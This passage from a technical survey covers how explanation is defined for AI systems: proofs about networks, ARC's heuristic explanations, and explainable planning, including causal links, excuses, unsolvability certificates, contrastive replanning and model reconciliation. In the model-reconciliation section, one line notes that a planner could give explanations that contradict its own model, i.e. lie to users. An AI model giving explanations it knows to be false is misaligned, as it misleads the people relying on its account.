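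Proofs that reflected more understanding of the network were shorter, but shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. To isolate the effect of understanding, Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind across networks. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and the more nearly this was true of a network, the tighter the guarantee was. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of this assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

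This criterion handles the complete printout well, because the printout is a valid proof but a very long one. It also puts rival explanations on a common scale, although two could still tie. Its main weakness is that a proof must cover the worst case for everything it does not explain. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network at once, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the proof had to cover the case where all the errors added up in the most harmful way, and this made the guarantee worthless.

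### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems, funded this work but doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it is a sensible guess for anyone who knows of no pattern in them. A heuristic explanation is based on guesses of this kind. The parts of a network are presumed unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and the conclusion may change when someone points out another. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes such arguments as checkable by machine, like proofs, but uncertain,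 like ordinary interpretability research.

ARC scores these explanations in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

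| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing about the gate makes each of the 256 results less surprising. The last row shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the output is "*A* or not *A*", which is always true. However, the scores depend on which other circuits were possible. Counting the OR gate as one bit assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate, and a longer list of possible gates would change the total.

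ARC wants such explanations mainly because tests can miss rare disasters. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calculates that estimating the combined probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million samples in total.

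The same essay proposes a more exact standard, the matching sampling principle. This principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same time. An explanation could meet this standard just by containing the answer, so ARC requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network instead of one.

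The explainee in this definition is an algorithm. ARC expects people to find its explanations as incomprehensible as the networks themselves, so the explanations would not meet any definition that requires a human audience to understand something. ARC accepts this because it wants to use the explanations to calculate risks and train safer models.

The principle also requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, a mechanistic algorithm may count those hundred but needs a structural reason to infer anything about the others. An ARC researcher concedes in a later account of the agenda that it will not give readers a complete sense of the concept.

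ARC has since met the standard for one class of networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But these networks had random weights, so there was no learned algorithm to explain. ARC is now trying to extend the method to trained networks and expects this to be much harder.

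## Explaining a plan from the planner's own model

Unlike a trained network, a planning model lists its parts by name, including the facts each action needs and the facts it makes true. The oldest definitions of explanation in planning rely on this. Under them, an explanation shows that a plan works according to the planner's own model.

### Causal links

A causal link connects two steps of a plan through a fact. The earlier step makes the fact true, the later step needs it, and no step between them makes it false. The starting situation can stand in for the earlier step, and the goal for the later one.

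The Fetch robot's four-step plan has nine causal links. Three lead from the start to pick-up, which needs an empty hand and needs both the robot and the block at location 1. One leads from the start to move, which also needs the robot at location 1. The other five are:

- tuck supplies "arm tucked" to move
- tuck supplies "crouched" to move
- pick-up supplies "holding block" to put-down
- move supplies "robot at 2" to put-down
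- put-down supplies "block at 2" to the goal

A reader can see why the robot tucks its arm by following the links forward from tuck. Tucking lets the robot move, moving takes it to where it must put the block down, and putting the block down achieves the goal. Nothing in the model requires tuck to come after pick-up, because no link connects the two actions and neither undoes a fact that the other needs.

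Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, call such a link a validation and write it as ⟨*E*, *n*<sub>*s*</sub>, *C*, *n*<sub>*d*</sub>⟩, where the effect *E* of a source step *n*<sub>*s*</sub> satisfies the condition *C* of a destination step *n*<sub>*d*</sub>. All the validations of a plan together form its validation structure, which they describe as an "explanation of correctness". The structure is consistent if it meets three conditions:

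- Every precondition and every goal has a validation. If one has none, a validation is **missing**.
- Every source step produces the effect in question, and no step that could come in between undoes it. Otherwise the validation is **failing**.
- Every validation belongs to a chain that ends at the goal. Otherwise it is **unnecessary**.

If the Fetch robot's task changes, its old plan can break any of these conditions. A new goal of having a second block at location 2 has no validation. If the robot starts with a cup in its hand, the link that supplies "hand empty" to pick-up fails. If the robot only has to reach location 2 itself, the links into and out of pick-up and put-down become unnecessary.

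Kambhampati and Hendler used these conditions in PRIAR, a program that adapts old plans to new tasks. It removes the parts of a plan that have become unnecessary and plans new steps where validations are missing or failing. In tests with toy blocks, this reduced the computation needed for planning by as much as a factor of 10 to 100. The explainee was the planner itself, so the explanation didn't need to be understandable to a person.

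A consistent structure shows that a plan works, but not that it is sensible. Suppose the Fetch robot tucks its arm, drives to location 2, drives back to location 1, and only then picks up the block and delivers it. Every link in this plan is valid. The first drive puts the robot at location 2, where it must be to drive back, and the drive back puts it at location 1, where it must be to pick up the block.

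### Explanations as proofs

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turn chains of links into proofs in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and their relations. They write CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) if step *s* supplies fact *p* to step *s*′, and Nec(*s*) if the plan needs step *s*. Two of their axioms are:

- If CR(*s*, *g*, goal) holds for some *g*, then Nec(*s*).
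- If CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) holds for some *p* and *s*′, and Nec(*s*′) holds, then Nec(*s*).

For the Fetch robot, the proof that the plan needs tuck has three steps:

1. Put-down supplies "block at 2" to the goal, so Nec(put-down).
2. Move supplies "robot at 2" to put-down, so Nec(move).
3. Tuck supplies "arm tucked" to move, so Nec(tuck).

A second proof uses "crouched" instead of "arm tucked" in the last step. Another program then has to turn one of these proofs into speech, text or a picture.

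If the planner is sound, meaning that it returns only plans that work, every explanation of this kind is valid. But a step is "necessary" only within the given plan, and Seegebarth and colleagues acknowledge that a different plan may do without it. In the plan with the detour, for example, the axioms prove that the first drive is necessary, because the robot could not drive back without it.

Their system can also explain the order of steps when no link connects them. The Fetch robot must pick up the block before it drives away, even though moving doesn't depend on any effect of pick-up, because moving makes "robot at 1" false and pick-up requires that fact. Some planners detect such threats while building a plan and add an ordering to prevent them. The system uses a record of these orderings as further premises.

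Other axioms deal with larger tasks that the planner has broken into smaller ones. In one example, a phone assistant plans to open the photo album, select a picture and send it by e-mail. From the basic facts alone, the system might say that the user should send the picture so that it is attached to an e-mail. That follows from the model, but it doesn't explain why the user wants to send the picture. Seegebarth and colleagues therefore let the system combine "picture attached" and "e-mail sent" into the more general fact "picture transferred", which is what the user wanted.

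Seegebarth and colleagues tested the system on a plan with 26 basic steps and 21 larger tasks, and gave it two seconds on a desktop computer to find as many explanations as it could for each of the 47. It found all of them in 37 cases. The number of explanations per step ranged from 1 to 8,147, with an average of 961, because the number of possible chains can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal. They showed that the system finds explanations quickly, but did not test whether the explanations helped anyone. They left the choice among explanations to later work, and suggested basing it on length and on what the user already knows.

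### Where causal links mislead

Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, argue that these chains can get a robot's reasons backwards. Suppose a robot has to serve a coke and always keep one in the fridge. It serves the only coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling requires an empty space, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. A system that treats every link as a purpose will give refilling the fridge as the robot's reason for serving the coke.

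Causal links can also be absent where people see an obvious reason for an action. For example, a robot may pass too close to someone and then apologize. The robot can apologize at any time, so the apology has no preconditions and no causal link leads to it.

Lindner and Olz therefore distinguish facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. A fact *e* is a demander of an action if, with *e* false just before the action, the robot could have skipped it and still reached the goal using only later steps of the plan, or none. The empty fridge is a demander of refilling, and the breach of manners is a demander of the apology. A precondition that is not a demander is a proper enabler. The robot can then say that serving the coke left the fridge empty, which *required* refilling it.

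This definition gives an odd result for the Fetch robot. Just before the robot tucks, its arm is not tucked and it is not crouched. If only one of these facts had been different, the robot still could not have moved, so neither is a demander. The only demanders of tucking are that the robot is not yet at location 2 and that the block is not there. If the robot had already been there, it could have put the block down, and if the block had been there, the goal would already have held. The robot can therefore say that it had to tuck because the block was not yet at location 2, but not because its arm was out. The but-for test fails in the same way for a fire with two sufficient causes. A definition that changed several facts at once could pick out the arm and the posture together, but it would need more computation.

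Even under the original definition, deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, although a program can find causal links in polynomial time. For a real robot with a three-step plan, computing the links and the sentences took 120 milliseconds. Lindner and Olz leave some problems open, such as which action to credit when two actions achieve the same goal.

### Explaining an observation by finding a plan

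Planning can also explain events that no planner chose. Suppose a worker leaves the Fetch robot and the block at location 1 and later finds the block at location 2. A planner can search for a sequence of actions that leads from the first situation to the second, as it would for any plan. That plan would explain what the worker found, so here it is the explanans rather than the explanandum.

Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2011), in *Preferred Explanations*, use this correspondence to generate explanations of observed behaviour, for example to diagnose faults or recognize what someone is doing. Many sequences of actions usually fit the observations. The robot could, for instance, have made several unnecessary trips before delivering the block. Sohrabi and colleagues therefore let a designer specify which explanations are preferable, using a logic for describing earlier events. The explanations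 can still include only events that the model allows, so if the model contains no people who carry blocks, no explanation will include a person carrying the block.

### Excuses when there is no plan

When a planner finds no plan, there are no links to follow. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, explain the failure by describing a small change that would have made the task solvable. A household robot that cannot tidy the kitchen might report that it could do so if the kitchen door were unlocked. Their definitions become stricter in stages:

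- An **excuse** is a change to the initial state that makes an unsolvable task solvable. It may add objects but not remove any, and it may not change a fact that could directly achieve the goal. "I could tidy the table if it were already tidy" is therefore not an excuse.
- An excuse is **acceptable** if no other excuse makes only some of the same changes.
- An acceptable excuse is **good** if no better one accounts for it. If the robot has no key, "if I had a key" is better than "if the door were unlocked", because with a key the robot could unlock the door itself.
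- A good excuse is **perfect** if it has the lowest cost, given a cost for each change.

Excuses can also be circular. When the only key to the kitchen is locked inside it, the robot could get the key if the door were open, and could open the door if it had the key. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare this to the children's song "There's a Hole in the Bucket" and count both excuses as good.

They find excuses with an ordinary planner by adding high-cost actions that change the initial facts, allowing these actions only before the first real step, and searching for the lowest-cost plan. To test this, they made competition tasks unsolvable by deleting facts or objects. A fast search usually found an excuse within seconds, except in a storage domain, where it often took minutes. A search guaranteed to find the lowest-cost excuse often ran out of time or memory.

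### Certificates that there is no plan

Anyone can check a plan by going through its steps, but there is nothing comparable to check when a planner reports that no plan exists. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, define a certificate for this case. It describes a set of states that

1. contains the initial state,
2. contains no state in which the goal holds, and
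3. has no way out, because every action that the agent can perform in one of these states leads to another state in the set.

Such a set exists if and only if the task is unsolvable. In that case, the set of all states the agent can reach is an example, though a useful certificate needs a much shorter description.

Suppose the motor that folds the Fetch robot's arm has failed, and an engineer deletes the tuck action from the model. The robot can still crouch but can never move. An excuse for the missing plan is "if the arm were already tucked", because the robot could then pick up the block, crouch, move and put the block down. A certificate for the same task is the set of all states in which the arm is not tucked, the robot is not at location 2 and the block is not at location 2. Crouching, picking up the block and putting it down at location 1 don't change any of these facts, and moving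 is impossible because it needs a tucked arm.

The excuse helps a user, who can push the arm in by hand and ask the robot to try again. It doesn't help someone who doubts that the planner was right, because starting with a tucked arm would also have allowed a plan in the original task, which was solvable without that change. The certificate settles that doubt, and a checker can verify it without any information about how the planner searched. But it doesn't identify the tucked arm as the thing to change, and on a realistic task the description of the set could be too long for a user to read.

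One weakness of the excuse is that it changes the initial state when the real problem is a missing action. Göbelbecker and colleagues concede that changing the actions may sometimes be better, but they change only the initial state because there are far more ways to change the actions. Which excuses are acceptable also depends on how the model represents positions. If each location had its own yes-or-no fact, "if the robot were at location 2 as well as location 1" would also be an acceptable excuse. Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid this by using variables that hold one value at a time, so that nothing can be in two places.

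In *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (2018), Eriksson, Röger and Helmert say that without certificates, people have to trust a planner's claim that a task is unsolvable blindly. They tested their certificates on 702 unsolvable tasks. With the more successful of two search methods, the planner proved 223 of them unsolvable. It also produced certificates for 191 of these within the same time and memory limits, and a separate program verified 155 of the certificates.

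A planner's failure is harder to interpret in hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as the water level in a tank. Planning for these systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case, and a planner may fail even though a plan exists. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) proves that there is no plan using bounded reachability analysis, which examines what the system can reach within a fixed limit.

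Sarwar then explains unsolvability in two ways. One uses irreducible infeasible sets, which are sets of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped. For example, a pump that delivers at most 2 litres a minute cannot put 30 litres into an empty tank in 10 minutes. Relaxing any one of these conditions enough would remove the conflict. The other method looks for waypoints that every plan would have to pass through and checks which of them the system can reach. For example, the Fetch robot with the broken motor could not reach the waypoint "arm tucked".

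### What the questioner learns

All these definitions take the planning model as given. Kambhampati's *A Theory of Plan Modification* describes the validation structure as explaining correctness "with respect to the planner's own knowledge of the domain". Suppose a typing error in the model requires the Fetch robot to beep before every move. The planner will put a beep in the plan, and the proof that the beep is necessary will be as valid as the proof about tuck, but it will not help an engineer who suspects the error. Critics have called this kind of explanation a soliloquy because it takes no account of what the listener believes.

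Even people who accept the planner's model may not understand a plan better after an explanation drawn from it. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), the first expert systems explained a decision by displaying the rules that led to it, and a major problem was that this left out the system's goals and strategy. Causal links do lead to the goal, but the user still has to follow them. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, see a core difficulty in the gap between the inferences a system can make and those its user can make, and they propose simplifying the model to close it. Seegebarth and colleagues' system found 8,147 explanations for a single step. All of them were valid, but the definition doesn't help a user find one that is easy to follow.

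## Answering why the planner chose this plan and not another

Causal links show what each step of a plan is for, but they don't compare the plan with any other. Someone who would have done the task differently wants that comparison. In 2017, Fox, Long and Magazzeni called for planners that could answer questions such as why the planner did not do something else, and why its proposal is cheaper or safer than what the questioner would have done. They discussed what answers might look like, and later work defined the questions formally.

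The main difficulty is that the questioner usually has only part of an alternative plan, or foil, in mind. A user who asks why one robot fetched a pallet rather than another has seldom worked out what both robots would do for the rest of the plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, therefore treat the foil as a constraint and let the planner complete the alternative plan.

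### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues wanted to find out which constraints they needed, so they showed 15 people videos of plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 asked "why", 6 asked "what" and 5 asked "how". The researchers sorted the questions as follows.

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not in it? | 75 |
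| Why does the plan use A at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan, rather than in it? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than some amount earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does A not happen within a certain period, rather than within it? | 2 |
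| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

The seven contrastive forms cover 90% of the questions, but Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues had already listed the same seven in *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, after thinking through the ways a plan could have been different. The study shows roughly how often people ask each kind of question, but the researchers may have found these forms because they were looking for them. For example, almost any "why did it do that?" fits the top row of the table if one adds "rather than not doing it".

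The result also depends on the setting. The hypothesis was about people who know the planning model well, and Krarup and colleagues cite studies of other settings that had different results. People learning an unfamiliar tool mostly asked for definitions. When people asked about an agent playing the video game StarCraft, over 70% of their questions were "what" questions, often about things they could not see.

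### From a question to a second plan

Let Π be the planning model and let φ be the constraint, a property that each plan either has or lacks. Krarup and colleagues write Π × φ for a restricted model, and require that every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π and has the property φ. An explanation then takes four steps:

1. The user asks why the plan contains A rather than B.
2. The system expresses B as a constraint φ.
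3. It compiles φ into the model, which gives Π × φ.
4. The same planner solves Π × φ, and the system shows the new plan beside the old one, with the costs and the differences marked.

"Compiling" a constraint means expressing it through ordinary facts, effects and goals, so that the planner needs no changes. Suppose the user of the Fetch robot asks why tuck is in the plan, rather than not in it. The foil is any plan without tuck, so the system has to forbid that action. It makes three changes to the model:

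- It adds a new fact, "has not tucked", which is true at the start.
- It adds this fact to the delete effects of tuck.
- It adds this fact to the goal.

No action can make "has not tucked" true again, so a plan that contains tuck can no longer reach the goal. Every plan without tuck works as before. The Fetch robot has no such plan, so the user is told that the task is impossible without tuck. To force an action into the plan instead, the system adds a fact that only this action makes true and includes it in the goal.

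Deleting the "move" action from the model to rule out one particular trip would rule out every other trip too.

If the user asks why the robot tucks its arm after picking up the block rather than before, the planner returns an equally good plan with the two actions reversed, and the user can choose either one.

The main example in the 2021 paper is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to take one pallet to shelf 6 and another to shelf 1. A robot must set up each shelf beforehand, and the two robots cannot stand at the same shelf at once. In the planner's 20-minute plan, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. After setting up shelf 1, Tom drives to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do. If the user asks why, the planner must make a new plan without that trip. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes, and Tom carries the second pallet. The user can compare the two plans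 and work out that Tom left shelf 1 to make room for Jerry.

The user can then ask about the new plan or add another constraint to it. Krarup and colleagues call this a negotiation. At the end, the user may accept the original plan, adopt a different one or reject them all, and the system cannot detect which. The system doesn't need information about the user's beliefs, but it and the user must use the same names for actions and objects.

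### When the planner takes the question literally

A constraint may match the literal wording of a question without addressing what the user wants to know. Suppose the user asks why Tom did not set up shelf 4, and the planner returns a 23-minute plan in which Tom sets up shelf 4 and the robots then carry on as before. This plan satisfies the constraint, but the user presumably wanted to know whether shelf 4 could have been useful.

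Krarup and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring a chain of causal links from the suggested action to the goal. The planner then found a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. Setting up the shelf is now necessary, but only because the plan includes this pointless use of it. To exclude such plans, the system would have to check that no group of actions is redundant, which would probably take a much longer search.

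The answer to "why A at this point, rather than B?" can mislead in a different way. The compilation for this question keeps everything that happened before A, carries out B and plans again from there. The user might ask why Tom sets up shelf 6 rather than loading the pallet waiting there. If Tom loads it, both robots are holding pallets and no shelf is ready. A robot holding a pallet cannot set up a shelf, so the task becomes impossible. This is a good answer to the question as asked, but the user could easily conclude that Tom cannot carry the pallet at all, although it does so in the 23.5-minute plan.

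### What the comparison proves

An explanation by replanning is useful in conversation only if the planner finds the new plan quickly. Krarup and colleagues generated ten random questions of each of the seven kinds for each of 12 planning competition tasks, which produced 840 restricted models. The planner usually took about as long to find a first plan for a restricted model as for the original task. The median increase was under 4 seconds for every task. On one hard task, the planner was typically about a minute faster with the added constraint, perhaps because the constraint kept it from searching unpromising parts of the space.

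These times exclude the 86 restricted models for which the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most tasks. Models that forbid an action accounted for 30 of the 86, more than any other kind. Some of the forbidden actions may have been indispensable, like tuck. The correct answer would then have been that no plan exists without the action, which is the strongest reason for including it. But a timeout shows only that the planner found no plan in the time allowed. The tasks in this study involve time and quantities, so, as with hybrid systems, no method can always determine whether a plan exists.

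Asking several questions in a row made surprisingly little difference. In another test with 30 tasks, the researchers added up to 12 constraints one after another, leaving out the replacement question. The planner still solved 20 of the tasks within five minutes with all 12 constraints. Where it failed, the failure seemed to come from a single difficult constraint rather than the number of constraints.

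The costs need careful interpretation as well. Let *c*\*(Π) be the cost of the cheapest plan for Π. The foil is really worse if

*c*\*(Π × φ) > *c*\*(Π).

A plan for Π × φ gives only an upper bound on the left-hand side, because a lower-cost plan may exist. If the new plan costs more than the original, the foil may be worse, or the planner may have missed a better plan for Π × φ. In the experiments, some random constraints led to better plans than the original, and one cut a plan's length by a third. In such cases, the answer to "why not B?" would be that B is better and the planner missed it.

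Krarup and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a sceptical user can improve the plan. That is fair if the aim is to agree on a good plan, but explaining the planner's choice takes more. The comparison justifies that choice only when the planner can guarantee optimal plans, or can at least prove a lower bound on the cost of the foil.

### Describing all plans at once

Each comparison covers one foil. In 2020, Eifler and co-authors proposed describing the whole set of possible plans instead. *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this approach as explaining why a plan lacks a feature by showing which properties would hold if the plan had it. The user first lists the properties they would like a plan to have. The system then looks for conflicts, which are sets of these properties that no plan can satisfy together, although removing any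 one property leaves a set that some plan can satisfy.

Suppose a truck has 8 litres of fuel and three possible deliveries. Driving from the depot takes 2 litres to the bakery, 3 to the school and 4 to the clinic, and every route between them passes through the depot. The user would also like the truck to end the day at the depot, but it doesn't have to. If it doesn't return, it saves fuel by making the farthest delivery last.

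| Deliveries | Fuel needed | Fuel needed with return to the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 2 | 4 |
| School | 3 | 6 |
| Clinic | 4 | 8 |
| Bakery and school | 7 | 10 |
| Bakery and clinic | 8 | 12 |
| School and clinic | 10 | 14 |
| All three | 14 | 18 |

With 8 litres there are three conflicts:

- {school, clinic}
- {bakery, school, return}
- {bakery, clinic, return}

The truck cannot make all three deliveries either, but that set is not a conflict in this sense, because the truck cannot deliver to both the school and the clinic even if it skips the bakery.

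Suppose the planner chooses the bakery and the school, and the clinic asks why it has to wait. The answer is that every possible plan that serves the clinic leaves out the school. This answer doesn't depend on which alternative the planner found. The list also shows the user what they can give up to get a workable set of properties. They must drop at least one member of each conflict, for example the school and the return. Each such choice is a hitting set, the same construction that connects a classifier's sufficient reasons with its contrastive explanations.

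The stronger answer takes more work to compute. Ten properties have 1,024 subsets. A program can skip many of them, but each conflict it reports means that no plan satisfies all the properties in that subset, and a planner that runs out of time has not shown this.

The conflict between the school and the clinic also doesn't include fuel. A designer can include it by adding "uses at most 8 litres" to the list of properties and giving the truck a larger tank in the model. The conflict then becomes {school, clinic, at most 8 litres}, which is much closer to a reason. But a reason can appear in a conflict only if someone has added it to the list.

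### Why the alternative is worse

The same objection applies with more force to a comparison of two plans. Someone who learns that their alternative would take ten minutes longer may reasonably ask why, and some people who tried the warehouse system asked for "the logic behind" its decisions. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that explaining a contrast is easier than giving an event's full causal history, because it is enough to cite a difference between the causes of the two cases. Two lists of actions with the changes marked in colour show only which actions differ, so users have to find the cause themselves. In the warehouse they can do so by noticing that Tom would have been in Jerry's way, but in a plan with hundreds of steps they probably couldn't.

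In their 2024 paper, Krarup and colleagues assume that "because of the constraint you added" doesn't help a user who asks why the new plan is worse. Their method simplifies the original model and the restricted model in the same way until the two plans cost about the same, and the explanation is what it had to remove to get there.

In their example, a driver has to take meat from *a* to *b* and cereal from *a* to *c*. The drive takes 20 minutes from *a* to *b*, 15 from *b* to *c* and 10 from *a* to *c*. Meat spoils after 22 minutes outside a refrigerated truck. The planner uses the refrigerated truck and delivers the cereal first, which takes 25 minutes. If the user insists on the ordinary truck, the driver has to deliver the meat first, and the trip takes 35 minutes. If the event "the meat spoils after 22 minutes" is removed from both models, the ordinary truck can also deliver the cereal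 first, and both plans take 25 minutes. The ordinary truck is therefore slower because the meat would spoil on the shorter route.

A simplification α may remove facts, preconditions, fixed durations or timed events, provided that every plan for the original model still works. Let π<sub>α</sub> be the plan for the simplified original model and π′<sub>α</sub> the plan for the simplified restricted model. The simplification is suitable as an explanation if

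|*c*(π′<sub>α</sub>) − *c*(π<sub>α</sub>)| < *n*,

where the user chooses the tolerance *n*. This is a kind of but-for test, since the difference in cost would not exist but for the part of the model that α removes.

Too many simplifications pass this test. In the truck example, 489 of the 585 combinations the program examined passed. Allowing every drive to take arbitrarily little time would also make the two plans equal, but "if driving took no time, either truck would do" is a poor explanation. The paper therefore favors the fewest removals and, among those, the simplification that changes the cost of the original plan least. Removing the spoilage leaves that cost at 25 minutes, while removing the driving times brings it close to zero.

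Even so, eight explanations tied for best. The first one the program found removed the fact that records which goods are in which truck. Without that fact, the refrigerated truck could stay at *a* and keep the meat fresh while the ordinary truck delivered it. Formally, this explanation is as good as the one about spoilage, but it would confuse a customer.

The search can also be slow. It took 20 seconds for the trucks but almost three hours for a planetary rover that had lost its ability to sample soil and rock. Krarup and colleagues argue that people usually spend several hours planning a rover's day, so they could wait for the search to finish.

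### When the user cannot do the reasoning

Users may know every action, precondition and cost in a model and still not see why no better plan exists, because they can't check every alternative in their heads. Sreedharan and colleagues define this problem using a function Comp(*M*, κ), the time an agent needs to establish that a claim κ is true of a model *M*. This time is infinite if the agent cannot establish the claim at all. An inferential gap exists when the time differs between the person and the system, and it matters when the person needs longer.

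The claim κ is called an explanatory criterion. It states a limit that the foil would have to break to be preferable to the planner's choice. The actions in this work can have random outcomes, so there are three types of criterion:

- No plan costs less than a certain amount.
- No plan has any chance of reaching the goal.
- No plan reaches the goal with more than a certain probability.

According to Sreedharan and colleagues, every contrastive question that such a planner can answer can be reduced to one of these. For example, "Why not B?" becomes "Why is there no plan of that kind below this cost?"

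In their example, a user asks a household robot to bake a cake. The robot replies that it can't, and the user asks why. The criterion is that no plan has any chance of producing a cake. The robot's full model includes its arm movements, the chance that something slips and many skills unrelated to baking. Nobody could check the criterion against all of that, so the system simplifies the model in several ways.

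The system starts by leaving out facts, such as the robot's movements. In the full model, mixing produces batter half the time, batter with bubbles a quarter of the time and no batter otherwise. Without the fact about bubbles, mixing produces batter three quarters of the time. Next, the system removes chance by letting the robot choose the outcome of each action, so that mixing can always succeed. It also replaces the goal of a cake with the subgoal of batter, which every way of baking a cake requires. Finally, it leaves out actions that can never happen here, such as using an industrial mixer, which the robot could only do in a cake factory.

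In the tiny remaining model, mixing requires a whisk and the robot has none. The robot adds an explanatory witness, extra information that helps the user see that the criterion holds. Here the witness is a walkthrough of an attempt to make the batter, which stops at mixing because there is no whisk.

This argument works because each simplification makes the task easier. If the robot cannot make batter even when nothing slips, it cannot bake a cake in the real kitchen. Sreedharan and colleagues call a simplification sound for the criterion κ if, whenever κ is true of the simplified model, it is also true of the original. The converse need not hold. If the system also left out the fact about the whisk, the robot could make batter in the simplified model, and the explanation would fail. The search for an explanation therefore starts with a model that contains only the goal facts and adds back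 as few others as it can until κ holds.

The Fetch robot shows how this can be combined with a compiled question. If we forbid tuck as before, the task has no plan. The restricted model has nine facts, but four are enough to show that it is unsolvable: "block at 2", "robot at 2", "arm tucked" and "has not tucked". The first three also appear in the certificate for the robot with the broken motor. Whether the robot's hand is empty or the robot has crouched makes no difference. A model with only these four facts explains more than a report that there is no plan without tuck, and a person can check it in a few seconds.

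The two ways of simplifying a model are closely related. Sreedharan and colleagues remove as much as they can while the criterion still holds, and what is left is the explanation. For Krarup and colleagues, the explanation is what they remove, and they remove only enough to make the difference disappear. If the question is only whether a plan exists, and both methods choose from the same list of simplifications, these two kinds of explanation correspond to a classifier's sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, and the full set of either kind determines the other. In the Fetch example, the fact "arm tucked" belongs to the small model that shows there is no plan, and removing that fact alone would allow a plan.

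Soundness guarantees only claims about what the robot cannot do. The user may conclude from the simplified model that the robot would bake the cake if it had a whisk. But that model leaves out the arm's movements, and the robot might be unable to open the oven. Sreedharan and colleagues require the system to tell the user that the model is a simplification and, where possible, to describe how it differs from the real one. Before buying a whisk, the user should have the planner solve the full task with the whisk added.

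The definition also relies on Comp, which describes how long a person needs. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that an exact account of Comp would be hard to obtain, and their program uses substitutes such as a solver's running time and the length of the description. Relying on such substitutes is the weakness of measuring interpretability by computational complexity, although Sreedharan and colleagues also tested their simplifications on people, who answered faster with the simplified model. Finding a simple model can take far longer than solving the original task. On one set of air-travel tasks, a solver needed about nine minutes for the original models and little more than a second for the simplified ones, but the search for the simplified models took over three hours on average.

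Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the user has no earlier beliefs about the task and will accept the simplified model and reason from it. But a user might already think that the robot could mix the batter with a fork. The simplified model contains no such action, and neither the missing whisk nor the walk through the failed attempt gives that user any reason to think that a fork would not work.

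## Explaining a plan to someone who has a different model of the task

A user who thinks the household robot could mix batter with a fork has a different model of the task from the robot's. So does an onlooker who doesn't know that the Fetch robot can drive only with its arm tucked. A list of causal links may not help these people, because they judge a plan by their own beliefs about what the robot can do. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation, in which the planner keeps its plan and explains it by correcting the person's model of the task until the plan looks optimal in that model.

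### Two models written as sets of statements

Let *M*<sup>R</sup> be the robot's model and *M*<sup>H</sup> the person's. To compare the two, Chakraborti and colleagues write each model as a set of statements. A statement can give a fact about the initial state, a fact in the goal, or an action's precondition, add effect, delete effect or cost. The models differ in the statements that only one of them contains.

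Each edit adds one statement to the person's model or removes one. It may add only statements that are in the robot's model and remove only statements that are not, so the explanation never contradicts the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could give explanations that contradict its own model. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss such lies in their book on human-AI interaction.

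In the Fetch example, the person thinks that the robot can move whatever the position of its arm and body, and that tucking the arm doesn't lower the body. Three statements are missing from the person's model:

- **needs tuck**: moving requires a tucked arm
- **needs crouch**: moving requires a crouched body
- **tuck lowers**: tucking the arm also lowers the body

The person therefore expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put the block down.

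### Complete and monotonic explanations

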